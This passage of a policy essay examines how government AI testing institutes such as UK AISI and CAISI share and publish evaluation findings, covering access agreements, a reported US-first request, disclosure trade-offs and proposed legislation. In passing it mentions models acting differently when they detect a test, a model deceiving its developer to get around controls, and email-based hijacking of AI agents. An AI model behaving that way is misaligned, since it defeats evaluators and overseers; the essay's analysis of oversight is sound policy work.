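| July 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain | AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity |

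The language exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Both people and an AI model graded the answers. The agent exercise used public benchmarks and a mix of open and closed models. *AI safety science*, a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the exercises as a way to measure AI capabilities and risks more accurately.

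The network published the participants, subjects and lessons about method from its testing exercises. It could be this open because the exercises involved little confidential material. Testing a downloadable model on public questions requires no confidentiality agreement. But the exercises were designed to improve testing, so they provide little evidence about whether a new frontier model is dangerous. The network also works on best practice in evaluation, including at a meeting in Seoul that the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026.

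Reports by two institutes can be more informative about a particular model. In their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI counted how often the model reached each stage of building an attack. Kimi K3 didn't gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The institutes also disclosed that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't prevented it from attempting attacks, and that their estimate of its overall cyber skill came from a single benchmark, according to NIST.

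The same report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, but CAISI's own report six days earlier had given it 21.4%. The difference is small and may come from a different set-up or from chance, but it shows why institutes need to agree on methods before they compare each other's numbers.

### Which findings do institutes share privately?

At the network's first meeting, members promised to share research, evaluation results and tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tried to work out what that should mean. He proposes asking whether a useful piece of information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security.

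If the answer to both questions is no, the British and American institutes should share the material by default. Examples include testing software, evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident. If either answer is clearly yes, they shouldn't share the material with the whole network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Restricted material includes model weights, access to unreleased models and test results that a partner would receive before launch.

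Thurnherr puts most of the difficult material in a "gray area", including detailed test methods and results that partners receive after launch. Sharing these would help other institutes run their own tests, but leaked methods could help someone get dangerous answers from a model. Companies might also stop cooperating if their results were shared too widely. Institutes that share everything may also all adopt the same flawed method without noticing the flaw.

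The framework is one researcher's proposal, but the published agreements fit it fairly well.

| Agreement | What the partners plan to share | Does the published text mention access to models? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, April 2024 | Joint tests, research, staff | Yes |
| Australia and Canada, March 2026 | Information on risks, methods and evaluations | No |
| Britain and Australia, May 2026 | Information on capabilities, best practice and research | No |
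| Britain and Germany, June 2026 | Best practice and expertise | No |

The agreement with the United States went furthest. UK AISI described it in 2024 as a commitment to test models jointly and share access to them.

Britain's 2026 agreements are more modest. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* promises to exchange information on frontier capabilities and mentions possible staff exchanges. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research, but has nothing on confidentiality or publication. The agreement with Germany, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, doesn't mention test results. In it, the German minister noted that the EU's AI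 Office has its own powers.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) is the best public guide to the detailed terms of such agreements, although Britain isn't a party to it. The memorandum doesn't authorise either country to share classified information. Each is expected to treat what it receives as confidential and to try to give "reasonable notice" before disclosing it to anyone else. The two countries also coordinate public announcements about their joint work.

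None of this is legally binding, and it calls only for notice, not permission. Canada could tell Australia that it planned to publish an Australian finding and do so the following week, even if Australia objected, but it would then probably receive no more findings.

### How one finding picks up several sets of rules

Suppose an American developer gives UK AISI access to an unreleased model on the condition that only British officials see the results before launch. Testers working with the National Cyber Security Centre find that the model can take over a type of controller used in water treatment plants. Australian water companies use the same controller, so UK AISI wants to warn its Australian partner.

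1. UK AISI asks the developer, because its access terms don't allow the finding to leave the British government. The developer agrees if Australia doesn't learn which model it was.
2. It then asks the National Cyber Security Centre, whose knowledge of the controller went into the test. The centre classifies the technical details, so only Australians with clearance may read them, through a separate channel.
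3. The Australian institute receives a short warning with both conditions attached. If it wants to tell the water companies more, it has to ask London, which has to ask the developer and the centre again.

Australia never signed an agreement with the developer, but if its institute published the finding, the developer would blame UK AISI and might stop giving it access to models. Intelligence services have a similar rule, called originator control, which lets whoever supplied information decide who else may see it.

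A freedom-of-information request wouldn't easily get around this. British law, for example, exempts information that another government supplied in confidence, though officials must weigh the public interest before withholding it.

Australia could test the model itself after launch. Under terms like those it has with Canada, a result it develops independently isn't confidential. But it would need evidence that it hadn't relied on the British finding, which would be hard to provide if the British warning was the reason it tested that controller.

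A better solution is for the access agreement to name the partner institutes that may receive urgent findings. UK AISI could also write a warning that doesn't mention AI and tells water companies to disconnect the controller from the internet. The developer would have little reason to object to that.

### The US-first request of September 2026

These arrangements depend on developers being allowed to decide which governments see their models. In September, the White House reportedly tried to make that decision itself.

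The first sign came early that month, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and mentioned work with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners.

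On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from ONCD, which had reportedly helped pause CAISI's publications in June. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

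A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official also described this as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy may be recent. RUSI, a British defence research institute, notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that Executive Order 14409, signed in June, already provided for the US government to see certain models before any other trusted partner.

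The security reason has some merit. If a new model can find flaws in American power stations, the US government will want time to fix them. But UK AISI is unlikely to attack those power stations, and its testers might find flaws that the Americans missed.

Neither company explained its response. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Anthropic declined to comment to the publication. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

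There is less evidence about OpenAI, which declined to comment to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported, without confirmation from either company, that UK AISI wouldn't get to test their new models. OpenAI may have withheld GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, or UK AISI may have had them before the request arrived.

The White House reportedly reversed its position within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it. Reuters repeated the story but got no immediate response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain's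 testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The public evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than for the original request, which a British official had confirmed.

UK AISI's tests of the Astra models, published on 1 December, fit the report because they probably needed OpenAI's help. The summary in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't mention whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. No title of a UK AISI post up to late October announces an evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. That proves little, because the institute hasn't published separate reports on most of the models it tests.

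### Can Britain still publish at or before release?

UK AISI usually published its evaluations after a model's launch, even when access was easy. Anthropic launched its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the joint British and American evaluation came out four weeks later. The evaluation of OpenAI's o1 appeared 13 days after the full model's launch, and the post on GPT-6 Astra appeared 25 days after that model's launch. Early access has mainly helped UK AISI to warn developers before launch and to publish within a month afterwards.

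A US-first rule would put both at risk, even if it only delayed British access. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 31 March. If American officials keep the model to themselves for three weeks, UK AISI has nine days left. That might be enough for a quick round of automated tests, but not for a thorough examination. If the Americans use the full 30 days that the executive order allows, UK AISI gets the model on launch day and can't warn anyone before the release.

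After launch, the institute can test the public version like any other customer, although the safeguards may hide what the model could do without them. It can't do this if the developer sells only to American organisations, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos 5.1. A British law requiring access wouldn't help much, because a company could comply by staying out of the British market. The EU has the same problem, since its powers cover models that developers offer there.

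*Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes Britain's access as "patronage" that depends on American companies and perhaps now on the US government. The reported reversal in October doesn't change that dependence. In June the US government had already briefly barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. An institute that has lost access twice in four months can't promise its ministers, or its partners in Australia and Germany, that it will see the next model in time.

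The pressure could also affect what Britain publishes about models it has already tested, because Washington might be less willing to share after an embarrassing report. So far there is no sign that UK AISI has softened its findings. It published its critical post on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story and while the request was apparently still in force.

A longer interruption would probably distort the public record in a different way. UK AISI could still download Chinese open-weight models and report on them without needing anyone's permission. Its publications would come to resemble CAISI's, with detailed findings on Chinese models and very little on the American models that more British companies may be using.

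## Should government testers publish more?

Government testers should probably publish more, though mainly a few specific things. They should usually name the models they test, give the main scores and explain what they left out. The arguments for secrecy are good for test questions, transcripts and working attacks, but much weaker for the rest.

### The case for secrecy

Government testers often know better than any outsider which models could do serious damage and which safeguards fail, and attackers would like to know too. A criminal who reads that one model breaks into most practice networks can stop experimenting with others. A hostile intelligence service that collects every report can work out what the testers never check. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls this the best available argument for hiding the White House's review framework, although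 officials haven't made it in public.

Such readers exist. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

Secrecy can make sense even when harm is unlikely. Suppose a detailed report on a model's biology skills has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause an outbreak that costs £1 trillion. The expected cost is £100 million, which is more than UK AISI's annual funding. The numbers are invented, but they show why a careful official might withhold, at least for now, a report that would almost certainly do no damage.

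Publication can also damage the testing. Developers can train their models to pass a published test, and a company that expects public embarrassment may give testers its next model late or not at all.

### The case for accountability

Taxpayers fund the tests, and they can't get some of the results anywhere else. If only governments can run national-security evaluations, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has argued, and the government doesn't publish the results, the public has to take a company's word that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims in general, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

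Officials can also distort a finding more easily if no outsider will see it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives reasons to worry about this in Washington. The investor David Sacks left his post as White House AI czar in March 2026 but reportedly still helped delay the June executive order, dropping his opposition once the review period was cut from 90 days to 30. Some AI developers have given large sums to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

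An official might soften a finding to please a donor or exaggerate one to punish a company. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, people asked whether Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part, which the administration's allies denied. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, relays Anthropic's complaint that the government had shown almost none of its evidence, and argues that the country had "no neutral way to settle" the dispute. Developers usually want test results kept confidential, but here secrecy left Anthropic unable to defend itself properly.

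Defenders and lawmakers need warning too. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, relied on a result that UK AISI had published in May. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year. An opposition MP or a hospital's security chief can use that figure, and it contains no test questions or model names. If the institute had kept it private, the minister would have had to ask the House to trust his account of the trend.

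### What does each extra detail add?

The arguments for secrecy and for publishing more are both persuasive because they are mostly about different kinds of information. Defenders of secrecy tend to be thinking of instructions for causing harm, while critics tend to be thinking of the conclusions testers reach. For example, if testers discover that a new model can break into a records system that many hospitals use, they could publish anything from one sentence to the attack itself.

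| Level of detail | Who gains from it? | What does an attacker gain? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Hospitals, legislators, voters | Very little, unless the skill is new to the world | Nearly always |
| Model's name | Customers, legislators, developers with better models | A tip about which model to use, mainly if it is open-weight | Usually, once the model is out |
| Scores | Researchers, people tracking trends | A finer guide to choosing a model | Usually, but pooled for weapons subjects |
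| Task descriptions | Researchers, defenders deciding what to fix first | Ideas for targets | In general terms |
| Transcripts | Researchers, the developer, its rivals | Steps to copy | Harmless samples only |
| Working attack | The developer | Everything | Not while it works |

A headline result passes the test that the biology report failed. If one sentence raises the chance of the £1 trillion outbreak by one in a billion, its expected cost is £1,000. The exception is a result that reveals a skill nobody knew was possible. After August 1945 every physicist knew that an atomic bomb would work, which was useful to anyone thinking of building one. A finding that a model had designed a new kind of pathogen might deserve care for the same reason, even if it were published without the details.

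Most of the accountability comes from naming the model. Without the name, the developer has nothing to answer for and customers can't act on the findings by changing supplier. The name is also the detail for which security and commercial reasons for withholding are easiest to confuse. Naming a closed model gives an attacker little help, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards and ban accounts. Naming an open-weight model helps an attacker more, because users can remove its refusals. Yet both institutes have freely named open-weight models, and the models they left unnamed are mostly closed, a pattern that security concerns can't easily explain.

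Scores need some context to be worth publishing. If a model solves 14 of 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so another model that solved 10 may be just as good. If a tester reports "70%" without the number of tasks, readers will think the result is more precise than it is. Adding that number doesn't create a security risk.

Task descriptions are harder to publish, because any description precise enough to be useful is also a list of targets. Developers haven't solved this either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a checklist of what such reports should contain. None of the reports gave an example question or full details of elicitation, meaning the methods testers use to get a model's best performance. Both omissions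 are defensible in this subject. It is much harder to excuse that none of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have proved the conclusion wrong, because a tester can state that a score above 60% would have changed the verdict without revealing hazardous information.

The people who would gain most from transcripts are few enough for an institute to deal with individually. A researcher who wants to check whether a model failed because of a broken tool could read the logs in a secure room. Publishing them would mostly add rivals and attackers to the readership. There is little case for publishing a working attack, and the disclosure process already handles those.

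### Are published crash tests a good model?

Critics of secret AI testing often contrast it with published car crash tests, as ABC News did. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has published crash results since the late 1970s. Buyers compare the ratings, so manufacturers compete on them.

The most obvious difference from crash testing is that somebody might well read an AI report to learn how to break into a hospital, whereas nobody reads a crash report to learn how to cause a crash.

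Crash ratings work because car buyers are choosing for their own safety, and this difference is less obvious but probably matters more for policy. A company choosing a chatbot has no such stake in whether the chatbot would help a stranger make a nerve agent, so the developer might not lose many customers even with a terrible score. The comparison is much better for weaknesses that hurt the user. If an email can hijack a customer's AI agent and make it send out their files, the customer will care a great deal, and a published rating could push developers to compete. CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek's models were close to a crash test in this sense, and CAISI could run the same tests on every agent on sale.

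Car crash tests also show that people tend to game tests they know in advance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, used to run one type of front-corner crash test only on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating on that side. The group then began rating the passenger's side too. The driver's side had still become safer, because a car's frame is as strong on the road as it is in a test. But an AI model can act differently when it detects a test, so training against a known test might produce no real improvement.

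Finally, published results go out of date much sooner for AI models than for cars, because a developer can change a model every week, while a car stays much the same after the test. The car agency can also order a recall, which neither UK AISI nor CAISI can do.

### Do companies act on published findings?

If publication is supposed to make companies behave better, there should be cases where it did. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for such cases in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026.

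They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They kept the 211 findings that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. For each, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate fix, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly credited it to the finding.

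They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%. Governments did little better, with some documented use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in only one case.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as getting no response. A developer that quietly retrained a filter, or fixed the problem without crediting the people who found it, is counted as not responding, and companies have legal and commercial reasons to fix things quietly. The paper therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

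The study also can't show whether private warnings work better, since it started from published reports. There are some signs that private warnings work. After CAISI privately reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

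The study weakens the simple argument that publishing a finding shames a company into action, but it strengthens the argument that publication lets outsiders check whether companies respond. Outsiders could count the missing responses only because the findings were public and concerned a model or developer they could identify. UK AISI's results for the Red and Green models, or for Model A and Model B, would presumably have been useless for this. An institute could provide much of the missing information itself by publishing, for each serious finding, the date it told the developer, the date of the fix and whether a retest confirmed the fix. Once the fix is in place, none of these details would help an attacker.

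Publishing more carries a risk that neither side mentions much. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that caution is warranted when experts disagree this much about the danger, but that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies and leave others to show that a model is dangerous. On this view, a stream of reassuring government scores would do harm, because readers would take "we found nothing" to mean "it's safe". The worry is reasonable, but it concerns how to word a report, and testers can write that they found nothing in two weeks of testing.

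### What happened when NIST let another agency influence it in secret?

NIST has already seen the harm that hidden influence can do. In 2006 it published a standard containing four methods of generating random numbers for encryption. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. The standard didn't explain where the points came from.

That mattered because whoever chose the points P and Q could have kept a secret way to predict the generator's output. At each step the generator multiplies Q by a hidden number, r, and outputs most of the result. It then multiplies P by r to get its next internal state. Anyone who knows a number e for which P = eQ can compute that state from the output, because rP = e(rQ), and then predict everything that follows. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities,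 which a computer does very quickly. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, demonstrated the problem publicly in 2007, though they couldn't tell whether anyone had such a number.

NIST kept the method in its standard anyway. In September 2013 news organisations, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a back door (Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summarises the claims). NIST then advised the public to stop using the method, according to a timeline by Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer. NIST withdrew its support in April 2014 (FCW, *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA*, 2014).

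NIST's standing advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, asked seven outside experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to examine what had gone wrong. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), contains their individual assessments and its own advice. The experts found several procedural weaknesses. The committee urged NIST to hire more specialists and to work openly with cryptographers. It accepted that NIST may consult the NSA, but wrote that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice "and reject it when warranted". NIST (2015) reported back on the recommendations the following February.

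The direct damage was probably modest. According to FCW, few people used the method, because experts had long suspected it, although the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products. The loss of trust was worse, because cryptographers had to wonder which other standards the NSA had influenced, and their doubts spread to sound ones.

CAISI is in a similar position. It belongs to the same agency, has a small staff, works with the NSA on the TRAINS taskforce and has reportedly taken instructions from the White House about what to publish. If a leak proved that an intelligence agency or a presidential aide had changed one CAISI score, readers would have good reason to doubt all the others, including the honest ones about DeepSeek. Gold reported that the organisations that wrote to the White House in September warned that unaccountable governance of AI would "likely lead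 to a loss of public trust". Dual_EC is the best evidence for their warning.

But the episode is a poor argument for publishing everything. NIST had published the whole algorithm, and outsiders found the weakness because they could read it. NIST hadn't published the origin of P and Q, or how much it had relied on the NSA. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is a note, which needn't include any test results, listing which agencies and companies saw the draft and what they asked to change.

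### Which arrangements could work?

#### Summaries with classified annexes

An institute could publish a short report with the verdict, the model's name and the main scores, and put sensitive evidence in an annex for readers with clearance. This is probably the easiest arrangement to adopt, since it fits how governments already handle secrets.

The main objection is that readers can't tell whether the summary is faithful to the annex. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the same problem for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a summary, and the disagreement can delay the summary or remove context from it. An exit clause is worse, because it lets the developer reduce the publication to a statement that a review took place.

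The same paper describes an encouraging precedent in the *Frontier Risk Report* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information for the report without requiring a right to approve the text. This is good evidence against the claim that companies will share secrets only if they control publication, though it isn't conclusive, since a company may fear a government more than a non-profit. METR also removed some supporting context without marking each omission. A government summary should mark every cut and explain the reason for it, so that readers at least know where to be suspicious.

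*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes more layers of disclosure, for private testers working under a public overseer. The developer and the overseer would get everything. A business that uses the model would get the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's secrets. Everyone else would get anonymous, combined results. This would serve customers well, but the public would get roughly what UK AISI gave it in the Trends Report.

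#### Publication after a fixed delay

Requiring reports to be published 90 days after a model's launch would protect launch plans and give the developer time to fix problems. It would also remove most of the discretion over publication, and so most of the temptation to hold back an awkward report.

However, AI moves too fast for long delays. A report on GPT-6 Astra held back for 90 days after the launch would have come out on 2 December 2026, the day after UK AISI published results for Astra's successor. A 30-day delay would be more useful for names and scores. No fixed delay is long enough for a method of making a pathogen, so the rule would need exceptions, and officials would argue about the exceptions instead.

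#### A duty to publish or give reasons

Parliament or Congress could require an institute to publish the headline result of every completed evaluation by a deadline or, if it withholds the result, a notice giving the legal ground. The notice might read: "We completed one evaluation of a closed model in May and are withholding the result on security grounds. We will next review this decision in November." Outsiders could then count the withheld results and see whether they were mostly about American companies.

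Officials would probably learn to give "national security" as the reason every time. ONCD claimed a national security exemption for the White House framework after an official had told reporters the text was unclassified. Someone with access to the report would therefore need the power to reject a bad reason. Even a dishonest notice would be better than silence, because an official would have to sign it and might later have to defend it to a judge. A notice would also have made it far easier to learn whether NIST shelved the CAMLIS report for political reasons.

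#### Closed briefings to legislators

Ministers and agencies could show the full findings to a few legislators in private. The risk of a leak is small, and elected representatives would at least know what the government knows.

Legislators couldn't do much with what they learned in confidential briefings. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, warned publicly that the government had a secret interpretation of a surveillance law that would anger Americans. He wasn't allowed to explain it, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents two years later. A legislator who learned that a popular chatbot had failed a weapons test would face the same problem. Briefings are useful as a supplement to the annexes but would be a poor substitute for the summaries.

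Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government about how far AI has automated their own research, and report important changes within four business days. The same group led the campaign to publish the White House's framework. The two positions are consistent because companies' data can stay private while the rules for reviewing it are public.

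#### An independent review board

A board of outside experts with clearances could read every withheld report and rule on whether the reasons for withholding it are sound. NIST's 2014 panel shows that an agency can find such experts and open its files to them. But that panel could only advise, federal law on advisory committees meant its members had to write separate assessments instead of a joint one, and it started work only after a leak had already caused harm.

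The usual objection is about who appoints the board, because a president who can dismiss its members controls it, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test models. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists a project that would take a smaller step by adding independent assessment, and published criteria for choosing trusted partners, to the classified testing under Executive Order 14409.

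#### Testing without exposing secrets

CAISI is working with OpenMined on a way for testers to score a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. In one version, the developer loads the model and the institute loads its questions into a sealed part of a computer that neither can inspect. The machine runs the test, releases the score and deletes the rest.

The methods for testing models privately aren't ready. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of testing private models don't adequately protect both sides' privacy, especially the evaluators'. Mistakes are also hard to catch in a sealed test, because nobody can read the transcripts to see whether the model or the software failed. Sealed tests suit a fixed list of questions much better than an expert improvising attacks on a filter.

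Marked summaries combined with a duty to give reasons seem the best of these arrangements. They would require few resources and no new technology, and they address the reports that vanish completely, which most deserve suspicion.

### What would the bills in Congress change?

On 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the news that CAISI had paused its reports, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. The committee also approved a bill for a voluntary NIST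 programme to track flaws in AI systems.

A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and perhaps harder to pressure. It wouldn't by itself require the centre to publish anything. Roll Call's account mentions no publication requirement, though Congress could add one in a single sentence.

Other bills would put the duty to disclose on developers. One introduced the same day would require them to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In July Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which calls for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). *Congress moves at tech pace*,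 an analysis of the bill, adds that the bill would create a public register of large frontier developers. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. A company would have to report a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, even if nobody was hurt.

If these bills worked, outsiders would depend less on government reports for ordinary safety questions, but they would still need them for questions about weapons, where private auditors lack the secret knowledge. The bills' prospects are uncertain. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

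### Will Britain give its institute a legal basis?

British ministers have talked about AI legislation for some time without producing it. In March 2025, a minister responded to a question about giving the institute regulatory powers by restating the government's "ambition" to legislate on the most powerful AI systems (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked that July whether the institute would get statutory powers, the same minister avoided the question and pointed to existing regulators (answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

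Parliament has become more insistent. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Nine days later Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

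In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British framework, including no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks on safety claims and no compulsory incident reports. The committee also observed that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model differ. None of the ten headings concerns the publication of UK AISI's own findings.

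That omission could matter if the committee's proposal becomes law. Compulsory access would remove the best commercial argument for secrecy, because a company could no longer punish the institute by withdrawing its models. But laws that force companies to hand over secrets usually also require officials to keep them confidential, as the EU's AI Act does. Unless Parliament included a duty to publish in the same law, the institute might publish less even though it had more access.

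An older proposal needs no new powers. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused the institute access to their models before release. A list of refusals contains no test results, so there is almost no security reason to withhold it, and publishing it would give companies a reason to grant access.

The government has decided to seek an international agreement before introducing a British AI bill, and plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to do so, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The institute is therefore unlikely to get a statutory basis soon. The Cabinet Office could still adopt a policy of publishing or giving reasons for not doing so, without waiting for Parliament or the G20, though a later minister could drop it just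 as easily.
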